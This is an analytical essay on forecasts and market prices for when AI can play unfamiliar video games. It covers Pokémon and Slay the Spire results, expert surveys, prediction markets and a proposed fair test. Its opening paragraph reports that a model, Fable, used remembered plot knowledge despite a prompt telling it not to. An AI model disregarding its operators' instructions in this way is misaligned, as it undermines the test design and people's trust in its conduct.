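Hu found from the model's reasoning that Fable knew the plot. It planned to collect an item called Oak's Parcel, which the game didn't mention until 141 turns later. Later it recognised a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall his team. The prompt had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games.

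Hu then tried the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal. Fable never got past the first route in 763 turns, which included several restarts. It understood how the ledges there worked but couldn't find the way through. Hu attributes this to the model remembering FireRed in much more detail. That is plausible, but it rests on one run of each game, and Crystal is also famous and has plenty of guides.

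The guides make Pokémon a worse test of some abilities than of others. A model that knows where to go next doesn't have to discover it, so a fast finish is weak evidence that it learns quickly. But even with a guide, the model still has to press the buttons and keep track of the team's health for 50 hours. Finishing FireRed is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can pursue a goal through a long game without losing track of it, which many people doubted a year earlier.

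Games written for a test avoid the problem, though they are usually small. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room adventure that its author wrote from scratch in April. Opus 5 was the first model to solve it in the author's harness.

### Comparing by computation

Cotra cares about Pokémon mainly as a test of in-context learning. On Planned Obsolescence, she argues that the fairest way to compare a person and an AI is by the computation each needs to reach the same performance. She estimates that a child's brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and a leading model perhaps 4 × 10^11 per token. Based on those figures, she thinks Claude learned the game significantly more efficiently than a ten-year-old would.

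A rough calculation shows why. In 25 hours, the brain would perform

25 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 9 × 10^19

operations, enough for a model to process 225 million tokens. A typical turn in Hu's run added about 1,100 tokens, so 100,000 such turns would come to 110 million, half of the child's budget. The true total would be somewhat higher, because this leaves out some of the model's reasoning.

Nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and Cotra gives no range. If the figure were 10^13 operations per second, the child's 25 hours would equal only 2.25 million tokens. The model would then have used about 49 times as much computation as the child and would fail even with the tenfold allowance. The figure for the model is also a guess, since the leading companies don't publish the size of their models.

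Reading Alexander's clause as a limit on computation is also odd. In the strategy game, 20 hours of a person's thinking would equal 180 million tokens by Cotra's figures. The sixty copies that played for an hour would stay within that limit if each used no more than three million tokens, even though together they had played 30 times as long as the person. Cotra's measure helps to judge how efficient AI has become, but it allows the mass practice that Alexander wanted to exclude.

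### Slay the Spire and its sequel

In the card game Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck over a series of fights and starts over after dying. People usually lose many times before they win, so it is a good game for studying improvement. The sequel came out in March 2026 with new characters and rules.

That month, *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2, and What It Says About AI* (2026) described how Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 played the game. The harness gave them the complete game state as text and let them keep notes between games. With a new character, they lost all four games before the end of the first act. They never understood that the character's skeletal companion was central to attack and defence, although the game described how the companion worked.

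Opus did much better with a character from the original game and got deep into the second act. There it met a new boss with a countdown. Opus waited to see what would happen at zero, and its character died.

The notes show why the models didn't improve much. Opus recorded useful facts about enemies, but Sonnet wrote, for example, that playing a card on turn 3 had been a perfect decision. Neither model's notes listed open questions or a plan for answering them. After nearly every fight, both models declined the same reward and treated its reappearance on the next screen as unexpected.

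Results have since improved a lot. In August, Cotra reported that agents in a harness designed for the game won six of ten runs at the sequel's basic difficulty, but none of 21 at a slightly higher difficulty. In October, Epoch AI published SpireClimb, a benchmark covering both games. The best models now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

Winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting is almost certainly better than a newcomer would do. But this win rate doesn't show how fast the models learn, because they may start out strong and never improve. Many guides to the sequel were also available by October, and a model trained after the game's release could have had them in its training data.

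### The Gambonanza challenge

Some successes depend on software built for one game. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reported that a bot using Python tools for its calculations had repeatedly beaten the poker-like game Balatro at what many players consider its hardest setting.

A $10,000 prize announced in 2026 rules out such preparation. In *10k challenge can AI finish a game*, the programmer who blogs as Vjeux offers the prize for an AI that wins Gambonanza, a turn-based game inspired by chess. Vjeux won the game in about two hours on a first, casual attempt.

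The AI may see only the screen and use only the mouse. Its developers can build any harness beforehand, as long as it contains nothing specific to Gambonanza. The AI may write code and search the internet, but not for advice about the game. Nobody may help once the game starts, and the attempt fails if the program closes. There is no deadline.

The prize appears unclaimed as of early December. That is a little surprising, because a slow game with fixed screens should suit current models. But it is unclear how many people have tried, and those who fail have little reason to publish their results.

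The challenge is close to Alexander's question in what the AI may know and how it connects to the game. It is stricter because the AI must win, whereas an ordinary newcomer might still be losing after two hours. But it is also more lenient, because it sets no limit on playing time. An AI that won after 30 hours would collect the money despite taking 15 times as long as Vjeux.

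## Expert and individual forecasts and how they turned out

People were forecasting when an AI could pick up an unfamiliar game well before Alexander gave it a 10% chance. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers a very similar question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Several individuals have also published dates or probabilities. The deadlines for some of these forecasts have passed, but it is often hard to tell whether they came true.

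### The survey question

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. The survey went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. It covered 32 tasks, but each person saw only a few, and 44 people answered the question about random games.

Under the description, the AI would have to play a randomly selected computer game, possibly a difficult one, "about as well as a human novice" after playing it for less than 10 minutes of game time. It could train on other games.

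Respondents estimated when this would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. A task could therefore be feasible long before any AI had done it, whereas the Manifold market requires an AI that exists.

The survey item is clearer than the market about time because it specifies game time, and it sets no condition on later improvement. But it has no pass mark, so an AI that succeeded at 60% of randomly selected games might or might not count. It's unclear whether the human novice also gets ten minutes to practise.

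### Three surveys, several dates

The 2016 survey produced two different dates for the random-game item. Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within fixed periods, such as ten years. People asked about fixed periods tend to give later forecasts, although the two methods should agree. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves from both halves. The average curve reached 50% after 12.4 years, in late 2028.

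In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reports a median of 2026 for the same item. He appears to have used only the answers from people who named years. The table shows both versions, along with two items about Atari games.

| Task | Answers in 2016 | 2016, both halves combined | 2016, Alexander's figure | 2022, Alexander's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play a random game at novice level after under ten minutes | 44 | Late 2028 | 2026 | 2032 |
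| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 38 | Early 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 33 | About the start of 2023 | 2021 | 2027 |

With only about twenty people in each half, a difference of a year or two means little.

By Alexander's figures, the typical researcher in 2016 thought the random-game task was ten years away, and the typical researcher in a mostly new group gave the same estimate in 2022.

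Alexander compares this with Platt's law, the observation that people always seem to expect transformative AI about thirty years after the forecast. He suspects that many respondents had no detailed model of progress and chose a number that sounded right for a hard but not impossible problem. In the six years between the surveys, the median date for random games moved six years later, compared with three years across all 32 tasks.

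In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, keeping the wording of the random-game item and receiving about 250 answers per task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the random-game date only in charts, where it comes just before the date for writing a best-selling novel. AI Impacts puts the novel at about 2030, so the random-game date was probably 2029 or 2030. This figure combines both ways of asking the question, so we can't compare it directly with Alexander's 2032.

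ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and forecasts for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier. The random-game item seems to have moved only slightly, judging by a chart that ranks the tasks by how far their dates moved. Both Atari items moved later. The 2023 survey appears to be the most recent in the series.

A larger survey is not necessarily more accurate. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), only 15% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. Grace and colleagues also had to discard careless answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later years, which cannot be right for a task that stays feasible once it becomes so.

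The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) acknowledges that its respondents know about AI but have no particular skill at forecasting. It also notes that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes fairly accurate.

### Did AI beat Atari early?

One survey item required an AI to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". After DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human baseline in the standard 57 Atari games in 2020, Grace asked whether the task had become feasible. To answer, she first had to decide how to interpret several parts of the item's wording.

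She was fairly confident about the professional testers, at least for the 49 games in which DeepMind had used one in 2015. She was less sure what "no game-specific knowledge" meant to specialists, but thought Agent57 met the condition under the likely interpretations.

The word "all" was harder to judge, because there are hundreds of Atari games. But researchers had drawn 50 of the 57 games Agent57 played at random from a longer list, and the rules for making that list shouldn't have favoured easy games. Agent57's success therefore suggested that AI could play the others too. The definition of "feasible" also gave a lab another year to deal with any that Agent57 couldn't play. A remaining worry was that developers had spent eight years improving their systems on these particular games.

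Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible. If so, AI clearly reached it earlier than respondents expected. The typical respondent had given only a 10% chance that it would be feasible by 2021, although just 19 people answered that version of the question.

Alexander later marked the same item as not achieved. He doesn't explain why, but he lists the task as beating "the best human Atari players", a much higher standard than beating professional testers. Grace's verdict seems better under the original wording.

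The researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 still put the all-Atari task in the future, possibly because they didn't know about Agent57 or because they took "all" literally. Their answers also varied between groups. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at the two original conferences with those who had published only at the venues added to the survey. The two groups' dates for the all-Atari task were 4.5 years apart, but their dates for random games differed by less than five months.

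The item about novices, which gives the AI 20 minutes of play per game, is hard to grade for another reason. Alexander marked it as not achieved in 2023, two years after his median date. EfficientZero's success in 2021 doesn't show whether the item was achieved, because EfficientZero had nearly six times as much playing time in each game and was compared with a professional tester, not a novice.

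### Games were late and writing was early

Alexander graded all 32 tasks. The forecasts from 2016 looked good at first, with about as many tasks arriving early as late. The forecasts for video games did worse than the rest. By my count of his table, six tasks had reached their median forecast date without AI achieving them, and three of those were StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari task.

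Alexander counted his own 2018 prediction about StarCraft as true but marked the survey's StarCraft item as not achieved. The survey's wording was stricter. It required the AI to win at least half of its games against the best players using only a video of the screen.

Angry Birds was the experts' worst miss. They were 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players by the time Alexander wrote, but it hadn't. Perhaps the task was harder than it looked, or perhaps no leading lab cared enough about Angry Birds to try. If a lab could have done it within a year, the task was feasible and the experts were right, though a grader looking for a public result would still mark them wrong. General-purpose models still played AI GameStore's remake of the game badly in February 2026.

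The 2022 forecasts erred in the opposite direction: AI did nine tasks earlier than the researchers expected and none later. Most of the nine involved language, code or images. The researchers expected AI to win at poker in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019. They also expected five other tasks to take four to ten years, and ChatGPT could do all five three months after the survey. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks had almost no correlation with the actual order.

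That weak correlation makes the random-game date hard to use, because the researchers might be roughly right about the overall pace of AI progress and still have little idea whether AI will reach the games milestone before or after the novels milestone.

### A sample of Steam games by 2026

In an online discussion in 2020, one person asked another to make a forecast about a task very similar to Alexander's. The AI would play random games from a large and varied set, such as a representative sample of Steam. None of the games could be in its training data, and it had to play about as well as a casual player trying each game for the first time.

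The respondent was very uncertain. Developers still had to train agents on individual games, and the respondent saw no reason to think success was more likely within ten years than later. The questioner was more optimistic, giving a 38% chance of success by the end of 2026 and a median date of about 2040.

The questioner's estimate started from computing power. Suppose that AI will reach this level after some further increase in computation, that the increase needed is at most 18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that every point in that range is equally likely. If computation grows by three to five orders of magnitude in the next five years, the chance of success in that time is between

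3/18 = 17% and 5/18 = 28%.

The questioner put it at 20%. A spreadsheet that combined this model with others gave 18% by the end of 2026.

Two pieces of evidence then raised the figure to 38%. Simple neural networks kept improving as developers made them larger, as GPT-3 and DeepMind's series of board-game programs had shown, and many well-informed people seemed to share this view of AI progress.

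The late median comes from a limit on money. By the questioner's account, developers were spending at least ten times as much on computation each year, and not even the US government could afford to continue that for long. If larger models hadn't succeeded by about 2026, progress would have to wait for new ideas. The numbers imply a very sharp slowdown. If the AI had not appeared by the end of 2026, the chance that it would appear by 2040 was only

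(50% − 38%) / (100% − 38%) = 19%,

spread over fourteen years.

The 2026 deadline is less than a month away, and nobody appears to have tested an AI on a representative sample of Steam games. A 38% forecast would not be badly wrong whichever way the question resolves. The expected slowdown looks more doubtful, because AI's game-playing improved a great deal during 2026. Some of the gains, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's on ARC-AGI-3, came from better software around the same model, which a forecast based on computing power alone leaves out.

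### One achievement per game

Many Steam games award achievements, which are badges for things like finishing a level or finding a secret. In 2022, a blogger predicted that by the end of 2023 an AI would be able to play a randomly selected Steam game and earn at least one achievement most of the time.

The blogger graded this prediction F in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025). It had not come true in 2023, and in late 2025 it still didn't seem fully possible, though AI might be "getting pretty close". A prediction about mathematics for the same year earned a B+, because AI came close to expert level on a well-known set of maths problems. The blogger had overestimated progress in games much more than progress in maths. The 2016 survey had also underestimated the difficulty of several games.

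This prediction is easier to test than Alexander's because Steam records achievements automatically, so testers would not need to recruit newcomers or agree on a score. But achievements vary too much between games to measure human level. One game may give an achievement for completing the tutorial, while another gives its first only for a victory that takes a beginner many hours. Testers could correct for this by checking which achievements newcomers earn in their first few hours, but that would require recruiting newcomers.

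The blogger also allowed for the possibility that nobody would try, in which case it should still be "obvious" that an AI could do it. This standard is looser than the survey's "feasible", and it would have been hard to judge if the result had been closer.

### Pokémon and Slay the Spire

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the year on Planned Obsolescence. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI was about 80% likely to be able to do by 31 December and one she thought about 20% likely.

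Her easier gaming task required an AI to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Developers were not allowed to train the AI specifically for the game, and its harness could give no more help than the one used in Claude's early public attempts.

The harder task was to win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player. Cotra required that the model not have trained on guides to the game. If it had, testers should choose a similarly complicated game released later. The AI would have a general harness and, like a human player, some time to learn.

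Cotra scored the forecasts in August, with help from Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. She counted Pokémon as achieved because Claude models had finished two of the games by June. She did not count Slay the Spire 2, because agents still won far less often than a top player would. According to Planned Obsolescence, the agents probably had less practice than a person would, but Cotra doubted that more practice would have brought them to the level of top players.

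Both verdicts are reasonable, but the Pokémon one depends on what "as well as" means. If it means finishing the game, Claude passed. If it includes speed, the result is less clear, because Fable took about twice as long as a typical person. Cotra thought its time wasn't very far from a ten-year-old's, but nobody timed ten-year-olds for comparison. The original forecast also had no rule against using guides for Pokémon, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar games than a win in the harder task would be.

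In January, the harder task compared the AI with "a top player". In August, Cotra specified a top player with 50 hours of play and gave the AI a comparable amount of practice. This is a fairer comparison for a game released only in March, but it sets a lower standard than a top player with unlimited practice, and the agents fell short of both standards.

The forecast for Slay the Spire 2 runs until the end of December, and models have improved since August. It is unclear how the best results in Epoch AI's later tests compare with a top player's results after 50 hours of play, and some of the models may have been trained on guides. The verdict could therefore depend on whether Cotra applies her rule about choosing a newer game.

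Across all ten forecasts, she estimated that AI was reaching such tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was far ahead of her forecasts in maths but only a bit ahead in gaming. A year earlier, she had instead overestimated progress on almost every benchmark she forecast for 2025.

Sceptics' forecasts can be just as hard to grade. In *Oh no, OpenAI hasn’t been meaningfully advancing the frontier*, an online discussion, one participant gave a 76% chance that by the end of 2025 AI would not play games like Pokémon competently without training for them. Claude had not finished a Pokémon game by then, which supports the forecast. But the forecast covered only ability that came from larger models and from training on maths and programming. Outsiders can't check where an ability came from, because AI companies don't publish everything they train on.

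### Wrong dates, unclear wording and missing tests

These forecasts ran into different problems, and some ran into more than one.

| Forecast | Outcome so far | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| All Atari games by about 2026 | Probably feasible in 2020 | Date too late, and graders disagree |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes, by 2021 | Not achieved when Alexander graded it | No test under the stated conditions |
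| Random game at novice level by 2026 or 2028 | Unclear | No test on a random selection |
| Steam achievements by the end of 2023 | Failed | Date too early |
| 38% for a sample of Steam by the end of 2026 | No known success | No test on such a sample |
| 80% for Pokémon in 2026 | Achieved by June, according to Cotra | Vague human standard |
| 20% for Slay the Spire 2 in 2026 | Not achieved by August | Possible training on guides |

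Forecasters have erred in both directions on games. Those who expected quick success in Angry Birds, StarCraft or random Steam games by 2023 were too early. The researchers who predicted that the all-Atari task would be solved in the mid-2020s were probably too late, and Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have so far been slightly cautious. Pushing every date back to correct for the errors of 2023 would have produced poor forecasts for this year.

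One possible reason is that the AI labs' interests changed. Around 2016, the labs put a lot of effort into beating people at particular games, and many researchers probably expected this to continue. The labs then turned to language models, which quickly got better at writing and code but for years could hardly control a game. Once those models could act as agents, their game-playing improved quickly too. If this is right, a forecaster in 2016 would have had to predict what the labs would work on as well as how difficult each game was.

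Clearer wording would have settled the disputes about Atari and Pokémon, but it would not have helped where nobody ran the test. Most of these forecasters allowed for that possibility. AI Impacts asked about feasibility, the blogger would accept an "obvious" ability, and Cotra planned to rely on friends who understood current AI when a task was too expensive to test. All three rules replace a missing result with someone's opinion. That works well when the AI is far below or far above the required level, as it was with Steam achievements in 2023, but much less well near the threshold, where informed people can disagree about the same evidence, as Grace and Alexander did over Atari.

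The evidence from browser games, grid puzzles and Pokémon is now strong enough that many people would call the AI's ability obvious in slow games, but not in shooters or flight simulators. Alexander's market has no rule for such a mixed result. Unless someone picks games at random and recruits people who are new to them, he will have to judge from tests designed for other purposes. In 2023, Bayesian Investor gave a 45% chance that the prediction would be too hard to resolve, which may have been the most perceptive of these forecasts.

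## Market prices and how a probability is built

Alexander gave the no-practice prediction a 10% chance in 2023. Traders on his Manifold market have been much more optimistic, although the price fell by about a third between January 2025 and June 2026.

| Date | Price of YES | Traders | Mana traded in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 65% | 396 | 260,000 |
| August 2025 | 59% | 460 | 380,000 |
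| December 2025 | 57% | 468 | 390,000 |
| March 2026 | 51% | 539 | 460,000 |
| April 2026 | 47% | 551 | 460,000 |
| June 2026 | 43% | 553 | 464,000 |

The June figures come from Accrue, and the others come from saved copies of Manifold's page. Such copies are sometimes misdated. One labelled September 2024, for example, includes comments about Gemini finishing a Pokémon game in 2025. But the number of traders rises with each row of the table, so the rows are probably in the right order.

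The latest available price is from June, when no commercial model had reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. GPT-6 Astra, AutoPILOT and the Learn2Play results all came later, so traders might pay a very different price in December.

### Why the price moved

The price also swung between these dates. A trader writing before August 2025 was surprised that it had been below 50%, and it was 44% at some point between December 2025 and March 2026.

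When the price rose in 2025, traders on Manifold disagreed about the reason. Gemini had finished a Pokémon game, but one trader thought the price should already have reflected that, since Gemini had been making steady progress. Another pointed out that the big labs had started to use ordinary games as benchmarks, that the new ARC benchmark would be interactive, and that Google DeepMind was training AI in worlds generated by its Genie 3 model. A third knew of no good news about games and guessed that the price rose because a market on the International Mathematical Olympiad had just resolved YES, which left people who bet on AI with a lot of mana to spend.

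Sceptics mostly cited speed, but they also doubted that anyone could connect an AI to an arbitrary game. One optimist advised waiting a few months for models that were better at using computers, and another trader later noted that those months had passed.

Part of the decline needs no news, because every month without success leaves less time. Suppose traders in January 2025 saw a 65% chance of success by January 2028, spread evenly over the 36 months. After 17 months without success, the remaining chance is

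(0.65 × 19/36) / (1 − 0.65 × 17/36) ≈ 50%.

That would explain about 15 of the 22 points the price lost by June 2026. The effect would be smaller if traders expected success mostly in the final year, as many probably did.

### The AI traders' case for 30–40%

A Manifold account run by three Claude Opus 4.6 agents argued for a probability of 30–40% when the market price was 44%. The agents acknowledged that progress was fast, since SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in its training games, compared with 31% for SIMA 1. But they thought that real-time games would be too fast for vision-language models, that the few days allowed for connecting the AI ruled out special training, and that the condition on improvement was especially strict.

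Two of these arguments now look weaker. The agents compared a model's response time with a single frame, about 30 milliseconds, but people can't react that fast either, and AutoPILOT's programs are only a little slower than people. And improvement may be one of the easier conditions, at least in text games like those in Learn2Play Bench.

The fact that AIs made the estimate is no special reason to trust or distrust it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the best human forecasters beat AI forecasters by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments and were still ahead in May, though the AIs were improving steadily.

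### What the price can show

The market is small. By Accrue's count, Alexander's market on AI films had eight times as many traders and 26 times as much mana traded. In the game market, one Ṁ100 purchase moved the price from 64% to 63%. Someone else bought Ṁ10,000 of YES shares, ten times what a new account receives for free.

A few large orders can keep the price from moving. In early 2026, one trader offered to buy Ṁ3,000 of YES shares whenever the price fell to 47%. Sceptics would have had to spend about Ṁ3,400 on NO shares before the price could fall any further. The price in April was exactly 47%, possibly because of that order.

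Traders also have to wait a long time for their money. Suppose a trader can usually earn 20% elsewhere in the time it takes this market to resolve. At a price of 43%, buying YES is worthwhile only if the trader puts the probability above

0.43 × 1.2 = 52%,

and buying NO only if the trader puts it below

1 − 0.57 × 1.2 = 32%.

Traders whose estimates are close to the market price do better not to trade, so a price of 43% can persist even if most informed people think the probability is 35% or 50%. Traders can sell early, but only at the price someone else will pay. Before 2025, one trader who wanted to turn a large position into a charity donation found no easy way to do so, and others suggested selling it at a discount.

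The price also combines a forecast about AI with a forecast of how Alexander will judge it. Two traders could agree that the best AI in January 2028 will match newcomers in most slow games but not in shooters, yet one could buy YES and the other NO because they disagree about whether Alexander will accept that. Alexander discusses this problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, using the example of a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power. Its rules also covered a leader "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which, taken literally, might include one who missed an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift.

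Manifold says its forecasts are within four percentage points of the true probability on average. That average covers a great many markets, so it can't show whether one small market with a distant deadline is accurate. *Prediction Without Markets*, a study of American football, baseball and box-office takings, found that markets beat polls and very simple statistical models by only a tiny margin, according to AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, whose author co-wrote the study. Small markets can also be badly wrong. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* describes a set of markets on Covid with an average of $8,000 in each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, which they then did.

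So the price is reasonable evidence that a group of interested people thought the odds were close to even in mid-2026, but it isn't precise enough to separate a 35% chance from a 50% one.

### The market that allows practice

In June 2026, the companion market, where the AI may train through self-play, stood at 65%. Dividing one price by the other, as with Alexander's own estimates, gives

0.43 / 0.65 = 66%.

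If an AI can master random games with practice, market prices imply at most a 66% chance that one can also play them without practice. The limit from Alexander's numbers was 40%. The increase makes sense because today's general-purpose models can often start playing straight away.

The ratio is rough because the companion market had only 257 traders and about a thirteenth as much mana traded. If its price should have been 75%, the ratio would fall to 57%.

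### Narrower questions with clearer rules

Other forecasters have asked about a single game or a more exact test. Several of these questions are on Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of trading shares. For questions about dates, the table gives the median forecast.

| Question | Forecast | People | Main difference from Alexander's question |
|---|---|---|---|
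| When will AI learn Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes? | April 2026 (as of November 2025) | 62 | One Atari game |
| What will be the best average score on part of VideoGameBench on 1 January 2028? | 48.5% (November 2025) | 40 | No comparison with people |
| When will AI win Portal 2 on its first run? | May 2029 (November 2025) | 18 | One game, which the AI must finish |
| When will AI reach the main ending of The Talos Principle without being told to? | July 2036 (November 2025) | 7 | One game, with a hidden goal |
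| Will AI play an untrained type of game before 2026? | 26% (July 2025) | 56 | One new type of game is enough |
| Will AI match casual players at any family board game? | 51% by 2027, 77% by 2030 | 6 | The AI gets the rules |
| Will AI finish Minecraft in under ten minutes before 2028? | 44% (March 2026) | 146 | One game, at a very high level |

The median date for Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) kept moving back. The game is hard for learning programs because a player has to make many correct moves before scoring any points. In December 2024 the median date was July 2025. By March 2025 it was October 2025, and by November it was April 2026, so it was five to seven months away each time. Forecasters should move a date back when nothing has happened, but the pattern suggests that they kept expecting someone to try soon.

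VideoGameBench has vision-language models play video games from the 1990s, and the forecasting question about it uses the same date as Alexander's. The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the highest average score among a selected subset* (2025) fell from 64.2% in August 2025 to 48.5% by November. Forecasters were very unsure, with a quarter of the probability below 23.5% and another quarter above 80.4%.

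The forecasts for the puzzle game Portal 2 looked more pessimistic than Alexander's market. Metaculus gave a 25% chance of success by April 2027 and 50% by May 2029, which implies roughly a third by January 2028. At another point, Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) had a later median, July 2029. These 2029 medians now look late, because GPT-6 Astra finished the original Portal in September 2026. The run took almost 24 hours, about two of them active play, and cost $571, according to tbreak's *GPT-6 Astra completes Portal*. The game paused while the model thought, and the harness supplied the player's coordinates as well as screenshots. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* adds that the model had no walkthrough, though it had probably read about such a famous game in training.

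Peter Barnett created the Manifold market about an untrained type of game, based on Cotra's remark. He settled several points that Alexander left open. One new type of game would be enough, the AI didn't need earlier training on games, and three people who knew the game would vote if it was unclear whether the AI had reached human level. The price fell from 39% in April 2025 to 26% in July. It is unclear how Barnett resolved the market. Even a YES would be weak evidence for Alexander's question, because an AI could pass by learning Civilization and still fail at StarCraft.

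The board-game question comes from a set by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and it defines the human player unusually clearly. In Manifold's *Chance off-the-shelf AI system can play as well as casual player*, the casual player often plays similar games and has played this one for several hours, but has never studied strategy. The AI gets the rules, a video feed from a player's seat and the sound of the conversation at the table. Obviously illegal or nonsensical moves count as failure. These criteria are good, but with six traders and Ṁ199, the prices reflect little more than one person's opinion.

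Two other Manifold markets have rules that address common disputes, and Alexander's market would be easier to forecast if he had added either set. *AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes before 2028?* allows harnesses but bans human help and slowing down the game. *When will an AI figure out how to beat Factorio?*, about a factory-building game, allows general web pages about Factorio in the AI's training data but bans training the AI specially for the game. Its creator also promises to look for credible claims every January.

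### A probability in parts

A forecaster can avoid relying on the price by estimating three things separately:

- C, the chance that a capable AI exists by the deadline
- T, the chance that, if it exists, someone tests it on enough varied games
- J, the chance that Alexander, as the judge, then rules YES

The values below only illustrate the method. With C at 70%, T at 80% and J at 85%, the result is

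0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 48%.

This is close to the June price, but many other combinations would be too.

The simple product leaves out two ways to reach YES. Alexander might rule YES without a proper test, if the AI's ability seemed obvious. He might also rule YES on flattering evidence for an AI that would fail a proper test. Call the chance of the first ruling U and of the second F. Then

P(YES) = C × [T × J + (1 − T) × U] + (1 − C) × F.

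With U at 40% and F at 10%, the total rises to 56%.

The next table varies one part at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Part | Values tried | Simple product | With both extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI exists (C) | 45–90% | 31–61% | 40–69% |
| Someone tests it (T) | 40–95% | 24–57% | 44–61% |
| Alexander rules YES (J) | 60–95% | 34–53% | 42–62% |

In the simple product, testing matters slightly more than capability, because an untested AI can never win. If Alexander can rule without a test, capability matters most. The second version is more realistic because the criteria don't require a formal test.

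Recent results give reasons to raise C, but each has limitations. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game, on its third attempt, using a harness it had written itself. Kenny had tried to build such a harness by hand and has never won the game. But Astra could consult NetHack's source code, which gave it knowledge that newcomers lack. In August, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed DiG-bench, a set of games about making discoveries, in Import AI (2026). At one difficulty level, models succeeded only 20% of the time, while some people got everything right. Clark guessed that AI would catch up by the middle of 2027, about half a year before Alexander's deadline.

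C also depends on what Alexander would count. Suppose there is a 60% chance that he lets the game pause while the AI thinks. If he does, a capable AI is 90% likely by the deadline, and if he doesn't, 40%. Together these give

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%,

the value used above. If he announced tomorrow that pausing was fine, the total would rise from 56% to 69%. If he ruled it out, the total would drop to 36%. On these assumptions, a one-line reply from Alexander would be worth more to traders than most new models.

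Forecasters should be careful about splitting C into many smaller parts. An AI has to cope with several genres, play fast enough, do without practice, match newcomers and keep improving. If each of these five conditions had an 80% chance, multiplying the chances would give 33%, but that is correct only if the conditions are independent. A model that sees and plans better will probably do better at several of them at once, so the true figure should be higher.

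### A test that would settle it

A clean test would fix every disputed point before anyone draws a game. The version below combines the choices that earlier sections found fairest.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Games | Steam games with at least 1,000 reviews, released after the AI's training data ends |
| Selection | 40 games, five drawn at random from each of eight genres |
| People | Ten adults per game who have never played it, with three hours each and a bonus for high scores |
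| Interface | Screen, keyboard and mouse or gamepad, with a general harness published before the draw |
| Outside help | No web search, no notes from earlier play, and the same list of controls for everyone |
| Clock | The game runs as it does for a person, and the AI may pause only where people can |
| First session | The AI's middle result from three fresh half-hour starts beats at least a quarter of the newcomers |
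| Improvement | Within 30 hours of game time, a single copy reaches the level of the median newcomer after three hours |
| Result | The AI passes if it meets both standards in at least 21 games |

The eight genres could be shooters, real-time strategy, turn-based strategy, vehicle simulators, racing and sports, platform and action games, role-playing and adventure games, and puzzles. Five of these are usually fast. An AI that matched newcomers in 85% of slow games and 40% of fast ones would, on average, match them in about 23 of the 40 games. If it matched them in only 10% of the fast games, the total would drop to about 15, and it would clearly fail overall.

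Twenty-one successes would decide the bet but leave doubt about the AI's true success rate. By the Wilson interval, 27 or more successes would show with 95% confidence that the rate is above half, and 13 or fewer would show that it is below half.

Six months of Steam releases should eventually supply around 380 games with enough reviews. Flight simulators would still be rare, so the genre list groups them with other vehicle games. Before the AI plays, testers should replace any game in which all ten newcomers do equally well. For games without a score, they could agree on milestones in advance, and three experienced players could settle disputes by vote, as in Barnett's market.

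The newcomers would play for 1,200 hours in total, which would cost $24,000 at $20 an hour. The AI's costs are harder to predict. At the Portal run's rate of about $285 per hour of active play, three hours of learning per game plus the extra fresh starts would cost about $46,000. If the AI needed all 30 hours in every game, the total would be around $350,000. An AI company could easily pay that, but it is a lot for anyone whose only reward is mana.

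Testers would also need Alexander to agree to the rules beforehand. If he did, and someone paid for the test, T and J would both be close to 100%, and traders would be betting almost entirely on what the AI can do.
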